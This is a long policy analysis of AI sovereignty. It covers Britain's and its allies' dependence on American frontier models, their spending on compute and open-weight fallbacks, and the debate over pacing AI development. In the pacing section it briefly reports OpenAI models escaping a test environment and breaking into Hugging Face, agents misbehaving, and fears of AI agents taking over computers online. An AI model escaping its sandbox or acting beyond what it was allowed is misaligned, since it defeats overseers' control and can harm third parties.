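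| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training programme for one frontier model in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| One model at the frontier of late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| Cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power |
| Data centre drawing one gigawatt | Nearly $40 billion |

The cost of the chips and electricity for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. Even at the slower rate, a run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost nearly $7 billion in 2029. Growth may slow because developers are running short of power and capital.

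The final training run may also be cheaper than these estimates suggest. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Nvidia H100 chips would need about 34 million chip-hours to perform that many. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $84 million, which Britain could easily afford. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips of similar speed, could complete the run in about nine months if it did nothing else.

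Britain is much further behind in the research that comes before a training run. Developers need chips for hundreds of experiments, many of which fail, and people who can tell which results matter. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model, and think money alone can't buy frontier laboratories' accumulated know-how. In the nine months Isambard would need to train one model, American developers would probably release several better ones.

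Matching a model gets much cheaper as it ages, because better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level about every eight months. After two years, a developer needs only an eighth as much. The developer has to know the better algorithms to benefit, but Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

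### Researchers

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. It fell by 80 per cent in 2025 alone, which implies a fall of about 45 per cent before then. Woodward and Rogoyski link the drop to tighter American immigration rules.

The fall in researchers moving to America gives allies a chance to recruit, but it does not mean that researchers already there are leaving, or that those who stay away choose Britain. Migration figures also exclude people who join an American company without moving. A researcher at Google DeepMind can spend a whole career in London working for an American owner. A new British laboratory would have to compete with such employers, which pay very well and offer far more chips for experiments.

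### A frontier laboratory under American ownership

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It now develops Google's Gemini models, which compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the world's leading AI researchers therefore live in Britain, pay tax there and train British colleagues.

But Alphabet, Google's parent company, controls the models and has to obey American law. If Google had received an order like the one in June, which covered even Anthropic's foreign staff, DeepMind's British researchers might have lost access to models they had helped build.

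British-owned AI companies have much less money than the leading American ones. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to government figures reported by Computer Weekly (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, about eight times what all those start-ups raised in 2025.

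Private investment does not fully explain which countries have AI developers near the frontier. In 2024, private investment in AI came to $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). China's total was only about twice Britain's, yet China has several developers within a year of the frontier and Britain has none of its own. Chinese developers can draw on rich parent companies and on the state, and private investment figures may miss much of that support. British investors have also spread their money over many kinds of AI company, few of which train large general-purpose models.

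The most ambitious British-owned project is Lumen Sovereign, a model that the London company Cosine is building with support from BT, HSBC, BAE and other large firms. Cosine is training it on Isambard-AI, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). Vodafone joined the project in July. *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* (Mobile News) reports that Lumen will be able to run on networks with no outside connection, which would suit the armed forces and power station operators.

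Cosine plans to release Lumen's weights in late 2026. Lumen is unlikely to be a frontier model by the standard of Claude or GPT, although Constantin calls it one. Even if Cosine had used every chip in Isambard from June to December, it could have performed only about two-thirds of 10²⁶ operations, and it shares the machine with many other users. A weaker model may still be the best one available to a ministry that cannot let its data leave the building, because the ministry can run it on site.

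### Public money and public computers

The government backs such companies mainly through the Sovereign AI Unit, which has £500 million and works like a venture capital fund. UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* says the unit invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, although the website's description gives a maximum of £20 million. The unit also offers fast-track visas and up to a million hours of chip time. A million hours is about 3 per cent of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take, and about a third of what DeepSeek reported using for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024.

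The unit's first shareholding was in Callosum, which is developing AI infrastructure. According to the UK government, six other start-ups, including Cosine, received time on public supercomputers. In November the unit and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). These investments are sensible for a fund meant to find useful companies early, but they are far too small to pay for a frontier developer.

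British technology executives have asked for £20 billion, 40 times the size of the fund, in an open letter warning that Britain could lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). They would expect some of the money to go to companies like theirs, but the comparison with foreign spending supports their point about scale.

The government has made more progress on computing capacity. It committed £2 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and within a year of announcing the plan in January 2025, capacity had risen from about 2 exaflops to 21, mostly because of the Isambard supercomputer. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the target counts from the original 2 exaflops, Britain needs only to roughly double its current capacity. The government also plans to open a £750 million national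 supercomputer in 2030.

Britain may well beat its target and still be far behind. Roughly 10,000 of Isambard's chips can deliver forty exaflops, but leading developers now treat a cluster ten times that size as normal. In Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison of electricity use, Isambard draws about 5 megawatts and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

### What Britain has agreed with Washington

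Britain has tried diplomacy because none of this money can buy guaranteed access to American models. In September 2025 the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on joint AI research, shared standards, exports of data centres and models, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside it.

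The deal stalled almost immediately. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) attributes this to disputes over farm products, online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in early 2026, but by October the two sides had not agreed on the tax or the safety rules, and companies had abandoned some of the promised investment.

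In the summer the Trump administration threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries with digital taxes and told Britain the threat was "not a bluff", according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Andy Burnham's government then said it was willing to discuss its digital services tax. Kirkwood asks what Britain would gain by giving up its power to tax and regulate these companies. The memorandum, as she describes it, does not promise that British users would keep their access to American models, so Britain could make the concession and still be cut off by an order like June's.

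Defence cooperation is going better. In September the Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's AI office announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, including the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). If British and American forces come to depend on systems that work together, the Pentagon will have its own reason to oppose a cut-off, though that would protect military users better than hospitals.

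### Influence through testing

The AI Security Institute gives Britain influence that its spending on chips could not. Developers let the institute test their models, sometimes before release, so its staff can warn ministers about new dangers early. This access also gives other governments a reason to work with the institute, as in its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI and its work on standards for the G20.

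This influence depends on developers continuing to cooperate, and most of those with the best models are American. The British think tank IPPR reports in *Locked in* that the US government has asked laboratories to hold back new models from the institute. If they comply, the institute will have to test models after their public release, and its advice will be less useful. It would keep its expert staff and its tests, and could still examine open-weight models without permission.

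The government's science advisers doubt that Britain has enough influence. In advice sent in July and published in October, the Council for Science and Technology warned that without urgent action Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The council wants investment in skills and data, and trusted access to leading models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*), but it did not ask for a British rival to OpenAI.

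### If American access stopped

How much Britain would keep depends on what Washington withheld. In June it withheld two models from one company. It could also stop American companies from providing cloud computing, or block chip exports.

| What Washington withholds | What Britain would lose | What Britain would keep |
|---|---|---|
| The best models | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Open-weight models, running on any chips in the country or on rented ones |
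| Cloud services as well | Most of its rented computing | Isambard and other British-owned computers, and any weights already stored on them |
| Chips as well | Replacements and upgrades | The same computers, until they wear out or become too slow |

In the first case, most companies could switch to an open-weight model within days or weeks, although they would have to retest their systems. They would notice the difference most in cybersecurity, where open models lag furthest behind American ones.

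The second case would be much worse. Isambard could run about 85 copies of Kimi K3, at 64 accelerators each. Each copy can serve many people at once, so 85 might be enough for essential government work, but they would not replace the commercial services that British businesses use every day. Researchers would also lose the use of Isambard. This case is unlikely because American cloud companies would lose a large market, but the June order was also unlikely before it happened.

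The government has started preparing for the first case. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) describes the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme, announced on 2 December. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give government departments access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of running them. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces replace one supplier's model with another's without rebuilding the systems around it. The two contracts, which account for less than 3 per cent of the scheme's money, follow Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to keep a fallback and practise switching to it.

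### The European Union

The EU has larger plans than Britain. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, much of it from private investors, and originally included four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion in total, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. She also said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider technological aims.

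That is about €4.3 billion for each gigafactory, close to the estimated price of a 100,000-chip cluster, so the budget is realistic. But if each has 100,000 chips, the seven together will have 700,000, compared with about 550,000 already at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site. Europe would also split its chips among seven sites and many users. Its largest public AI machine today, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

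European industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as American, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI cluster. A cluster drawing 150 megawatts all year uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $105 million at an assumed American price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. European prices would add another $105 million a year. If the chips and buildings cost $4 billion and last four years, they cost $1 billion a year, so the more expensive electricity raises the total by about a tenth. Waiting years for a grid connection could do more damage than the higher electricity price.

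Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which was a very large sum for a European start-up but small for a frontier developer. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models. The ranking is based on user votes on Arena, so it does not show how many months Mistral is behind, and the gap is probably wider on harder tasks.

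Mistral is still useful to other countries. Its open-weight models are among the most popular starting points for government projects outside the United States and China, and a British or Canadian ministry that distrusts American and Chinese models can download one of Mistral's instead.

### Japan, South Korea and Canada

CNAS found that Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments outside the United States and China have publicly disclosed for such projects. Japan's main public AI computer, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. It is slightly larger than Isambard but far too small for frontier research. Woodward and Rogoyski say Japan aims to have a fallback in selected areas while staying part of global supply chains. No Japanese model is near the frontier. Japan is stronger in silicon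 wafers and chipmaking tools, which American companies need.

The clearest published example of what an ally can train is South Korea's A.X K1. A group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom built the model with government support and released its weights in December 2025. It has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Training used about 10 trillion tokens and took 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips.

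A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and token. For A.X K1 this gives:

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of 10²⁶. The group used between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. A year earlier, DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million on similar chips for V3. A mid-sized ally can therefore carry out a training run about as large as V3's. Whether the resulting model is as good depends on the data and methods, and CNAS judges that every government-backed model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. Isambard has more than three times as many chips as the Korean group used, so Britain has enough chips to build a similar model.

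Canada started earlier than any of these countries. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto did much to start the current AI boom in 2012, and Google bought their company the following year. As with DeepMind, an ally produced the research and an American company acquired it. In December 2024 the Canadian government launched a C$2 billion programme for AI computing, including up to C$240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses. Cohere designs its models to be cheap and to run on customers' own machines, and has not tried to match the largest American models. That strategy is reasonable for a company with limited money, but it means Canada would also have to rely on weaker models if it lost access to American ones.

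### What the Gulf states bought

The Gulf monarchies have tried to get closer to the frontier by spending heavily and accepting American conditions. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its agreement with Washington limits its cooperation with China and provides for a campus that could draw five gigawatts, a thousand times as much as Isambard. The UAE has also produced its own open-weight models, Falcon. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN has taken the same approach and has plans for more than $100 billion of investment and 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

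These countries are not democracies, so their success in getting chips shows that Washington cares about money, electricity and political distance from China as well as shared values. Britain has less spare cash and cheap power to offer.

The Gulf states have more computing power than most allies, but not much more independence. Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud" has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CNAS, but the American company Oracle operates it. Although the UAE had obtained chips by accepting conditions, it still lost access to the AI model Fable in June.

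### Who pays for sovereign AI, and who supplies it

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* has tracked sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China since April 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, a stated link to national interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. There was one such project in January 2023, and by June 2026 there were 184 in 67 countries.

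Many countries have projects, but ten account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment. Outside that group, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The amounts are hard to compare because CNAS adds up whatever governments disclose, from early promises to money already spent. The number of projects is also a poor guide to capability, because it includes small ones such as a 112-chip extension to a French supercomputer.

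Governments mostly buy equipment from American companies. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. A government that builds its own data centre no longer depends on an American cloud company but still depends on American chips. CNAS describes this as moving the exposure from one layer of the AI stack to another.

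Owning the chips is still safer than renting them, and dependence on foreign partners seems to be falling slightly. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and June versions of the index, although some may have undisclosed ones.

Most governments adapt a foreign open-weight model to their own language or needs. Meta's Llama is the most common choice, used in 14 of the 25 projects that name their base model. Hardly any projects used Chinese models before 2025, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds them in six countries, including Singapore and the UAE, both members of Pax Silica. If the best open models continue to be Chinese, that number will probably grow.

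Twenty-one projects are training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Most of the models are small, but small models can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model, to translate confidential documents, and found it did this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Only a few places, including Britain, South Korea, India and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of computing, models and data.

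### Four strategies

Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data on which AI depends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants governments to think about "partial sovereignty" and decide which kinds of dependence they can accept. The four strategies below protect against different kinds of dependence. The cost of the pooled laboratory is a rough estimate for ten members, based on one 100,000-chip cluster and one frontier model a year.

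| Strategy | Cost | Risk it covers | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier model | $3–5 billion for a cluster, then $1–3 billion for each model, and rising | Losing the best models for years | It falls behind within months unless the state keeps paying |
| Pooled multinational laboratory | About $600 million per member in the first year | The same, for all members | Members may not agree on who controls it |
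| Domestic inference on open weights | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A sudden cut-off | The best open models are Chinese, and weaker than the frontier |
| Bargaining with a chokepoint | Little public money, but lost sales and possible retaliation if used | Washington deciding to cut an ally off | Carrying out the threat would hurt the ally too |

**A national frontier model.** The £20 billion (about $27 billion) that British executives want would run out by 2030 or 2031 if it paid for training one frontier model a year and no computing clusters. This assumes that a model costs $1 billion to train in 2027 and that the cost multiplies by 2.4 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a national frontier model an unrealistic goal for any ally.

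A British company may be able to stay six to nine months behind the leaders for billions of dollars rather than tens of billions. The best evidence comes from Chinese developers. Moonshot got within a few months of the American frontier soon after a funding round of just over $2 billion. A British company could legally buy Nvidia's chips, which Chinese developers cannot do freely, and could study the methods those developers publish.

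But Chinese developers have advantages that Britain would find hard to copy. They can hire from a very large pool of engineers, and the US government says they gain a lot by distilling American models in breach of the owners' terms. If that is right, a British developer that obeyed those terms would have to spend more to reach the same level. It would also have to persuade British customers to pay for its model when they could download a Chinese one of similar quality for free. The state would probably have to be its main customer for years.

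Several allies could build a **pooled laboratory**. Together they could pay for a cluster more easily than Britain could alone, and could recruit from more universities. European countries already share supercomputers through a joint programme called EuroHPC, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants to extend this sharing to Britain, Canada and Australia. In June Peter Kyle, then Britain's business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU modelled on the one with the United States (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). By November there were proposals for a UK-EU "digital partnership" covering AI and cybersecurity (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

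Sharing a computer is much easier than sharing a frontier model. Members can divide a computer's time between them, but they have to make joint decisions about a model, such as whether to publish the weights and whether a member's intelligence agency may use it to find software flaws. A developer that has to ask ten governments before each release will struggle to keep up with competitors that don't have to ask. The members could avoid some of these decisions by funding an existing company such as Mistral and giving every member a copy of the weights, but they would have to accept that one country hosted the company and gained most of the jobs.

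**Running open-weight models on domestic computers** is the cheapest strategy and the quickest to start. It is useful even if relations with Washington remain good, because a government can keep its most sensitive data on those computers. Much everyday cyber defence, such as sorting security logs or deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model.

The fallback protects less well against a long separation. After two years without American models, Britain would depend on whatever China, Mistral or British developers had published in the meantime, and Beijing might have stopped publishing its best work. The fallback is therefore best for surviving a cut-off of weeks or months while diplomats try to end it.

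**Bargaining with a chokepoint.** A few allies could threaten to withhold something in return. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, for example, nobody could open a new leading-edge chip factory.

The threat would be difficult to use. American, Taiwanese and South Korean factories already have many of ASML's machines and would keep running them at least until they needed servicing, so a Dutch embargo would take months to hurt, whereas an American order can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. An embargo would also reduce the supply of chips to Dutch companies and every other ally. The Netherlands relies on the United States for defence, and the American technology in ASML's machines gives Washington a way to retaliate.

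These objections apply less to quiet bargaining before a crisis. Whenever Washington asks the Dutch and Japanese governments to help restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, they can request written guarantees of access to American models in return. Britain has no equivalent of ASML. The nearest is Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs many data centres use, but SoftBank of Japan owns most of it. Britain would do better to negotiate alongside the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans, and it could offer them the AI Security Institute's help in testing any models they gained access to.

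## Does caution hand the lead to rivals?

An American company that slows down loses ground mainly to other American companies. If they all slowed down and China did not, the United States' lead of six to nine months would shrink. Obeying safety laws is a separate matter, and has so far cost large developers little. People who warn that caution hands the lead to China often fail to distinguish between these cases.

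### The argument against caution

Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm campaigned against California's SB 1047, wrote in an essay opposing safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", Transformer reports. The argument is that safety tests and reports take time and staff, while Chinese developers keep building models. When a lead lasts only months, a few weeks' delay uses up a noticeable part of it. Customers then move to the better model, and the developer they leave has less to spend on its next one.

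Opponents first used this reasoning against state and federal laws, and in September 2026 they turned it against proposals to slow AI development. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed those proposals, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. In November Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that Americans must settle their fears about AI if they want to pull ahead. That could equally be a reason for caution, because rules that prevented accidents might reassure the public. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

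Others suspect Anthropic's motives. According to an opinion article in The Daily Wire, the company wanted regulations that would "cement the company's own market dominance". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation but shares some of this suspicion, because Anthropic was already winning when it asked everyone to slow down. A slower race does benefit the leader. That is a good reason for someone else to set the rules, but it doesn't affect whether the rules would help China.

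### What rules have cost developers

The European Union has detailed AI rules and no frontier developer, so people often cite it as a warning against caution. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

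Europe was already far behind when those duties began. Britain has no comparable law and still has no frontier developer of its own. Both are short of money, chips and experienced researchers, which explains Europe's position better than the law does.

The Act also applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so it gives Chinese developers no legal advantage there. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, while Meta refused. In December 2026, those three companies held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. They were already strong when they signed, so this doesn't show that the code helped them, but it can't have slowed them much.

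European rules have delayed some products. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, and blamed the complexity of European regulation. The main dispute was about data protection, particularly whether Meta could train on its users' posts. The delay hardly changed Meta's position against Chinese developers.

China has required developers since August 2023 to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a technical document from 2024, developers are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. China did much of its catching up with American models under these rules.

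This is evidence that a country can require checks before release and still progress quickly. It is weaker evidence about the safety rules that Americans are debating, because China's rules mostly concern the content models may produce and exempt research and services unavailable to the public in China. Chinese developers might also have caught up sooner without these rules.

California is a closer comparison. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, and their lead over China grew that autumn. But SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so a stricter law could still set developers back more.

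The direct expense of complying is small for a large company. If a developer needed 100 extra people, at $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year. That is about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but about 3 per cent for a company of Z.ai's size, with revenue of $1.6 billion. The Daily Wire's complaint has some merit if a law treats small developers like large ones. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did for most of SB 53's duties.

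Caution could slow a developer more through delay than through the staff it takes up. A 30-day government review before each release would mostly postpone sales, because the developer could keep using the model for its own research. If all work did stop during the review, the delay would equal a ninth to a sixth of the American lead.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in every state. Many want preemption, a federal law that prevents states from setting their own rules. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would leave some of the duplication in place, but it would also prevent a weak federal law from replacing stronger state ones.

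### Amodei's three steps

Safety laws usually slow developers only as a side effect, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing them on purpose. He wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

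He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

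Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. He added that coordinated pacing would give them this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The commercial half of that claim depends on the slowdown being coordinated, because if all the leading companies slow down by the same amount, none loses customers to the others. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Governments could avoid the legal problem by setting the limits themselves, which would also answer Karpf's objection to letting the industry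 police itself.

The part of the claim about nations is harder to defend, because an agreement among democracies would not bind China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, so his case for pacing relies partly on the chip controls from the first view.

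### When one company slows

Amodei tested part of his proposal on his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he again rejected a complete pause and set out principles for a federal law. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

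Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. The price had been volatile since the company's stock-market listing, so one morning's rise is weak evidence about the long-term consequences, but investors did not seem to expect a disaster.

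If Anthropic does lose customers because of the delay, most will probably go to OpenAI or Google. On the December index, OpenAI's best model was three points behind Anthropic's, so the American lead would have shrunk very little even if Anthropic had closed down.

The same competition makes companies reluctant to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but gains by carrying on whatever the others do. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

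Slowing down may also prevent worse delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and that the company notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A steadier pace might have been just as fast overall. A six-week delay meant to prevent a three-month stoppage would save time on average only if it cut the chance of that stoppage by more than about 46 percentage points. A smaller reduction could still justify the delay, because an accident can harm people outside the company.

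### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI could gradually take over AI research. To estimate a policy's effect, its forecasters run the model with and without the policy and compare when AI reaches various milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continued made dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much later they would arrive.

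Delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous AI by only an estimated few days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They can still test new methods on smaller models and improve existing ones, so when pretraining starts in January they should know more than they did in November. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic makes its next model in the meantime, or how many sales it loses by releasing that model later. But it weakens the argument that the delay helps China, because postponing dangerous AI by a few days can't use up much of the American lead.

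Amodei also wants to slow AI's self-improvement with a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures model to test a 60-day wait. They found that the delay would be fairly short because researchers could keep using their previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

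*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company uses to make its models more capable.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
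| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

All these figures come from people at one forecasting group or users of its model, and the range of possible outcomes is wide. Lifland's waiting-period estimates also assume that developers apply the rule to every small improvement throughout the period of rapid progress. The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers: a limit on research compute slows progress more than a pause in one kind of training, because during a pause developers can move their chips to other experiments.

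Such a cap need not reduce sales. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. It could then sell its existing models to far more customers, at least until a competitor outside the agreement offered something better.

Developers have not agreed on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other measures would work better, because a company could build a very capable model that still had high perplexity.

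### When one country slows

If Washington made every American company slow down, their ranking might not change, but China could catch up. Suppose the United States leads by six to nine months of progress and both countries are moving at the same speed. If American developers halved their speed, China would gain half a month every month and draw level in 12 to 18 months. American developers would have made six to nine months of normal progress by then, so slowing down would have given them six to nine months of extra time. If they stopped completely, they would gain the same amount of extra time, but China would draw level in six to nine months.

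So if China keeps its pace, the United States can gain no more extra time than the length of its lead, however gradually it slows down. Amodei wants a year or two, which is longer than that lead. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be far too short, because making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years. He would pause American research as soon as possible to show China that Washington was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

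China might slow down too, though. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. If this reduced Chinese progress by a quarter in the example above, China would need 24 to 36 months to catch up, and American developers would gain 12 to 18 extra months. *America First*, an essay on the same question, also argues that an American slowdown would hold back foreign open models, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

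How much an American slowdown would also slow China depends on how much China relies on copying. If distillation accounts for six to nine months of Chinese progress, as Chhabra believes, an American slowdown should slow China considerably. There is more reason to fear a slowdown if Chinese laboratories advance mostly through their own research.

The example also assumes that American progress would otherwise continue at its present speed. If AI research is about to accelerate, pacing might only prevent American developers from speeding up. The lead would then grow less than it could have, but it would not necessarily shrink.

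### Whether the compute lead makes pacing affordable

Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its real advantage is compute, of which it has about nine times as much as China. Under this slowdown, which he calls "pacing", American developers would do research below their maximum speed but keep deploying AI widely.

The first part of the argument concerns research speed. With 3.5 times a Chinese counterpart's compute, a leading American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5:

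√3.5 ≈ 1.87

An American laboratory could therefore match the research speed of an equally capable Chinese laboratory with less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would still grow.

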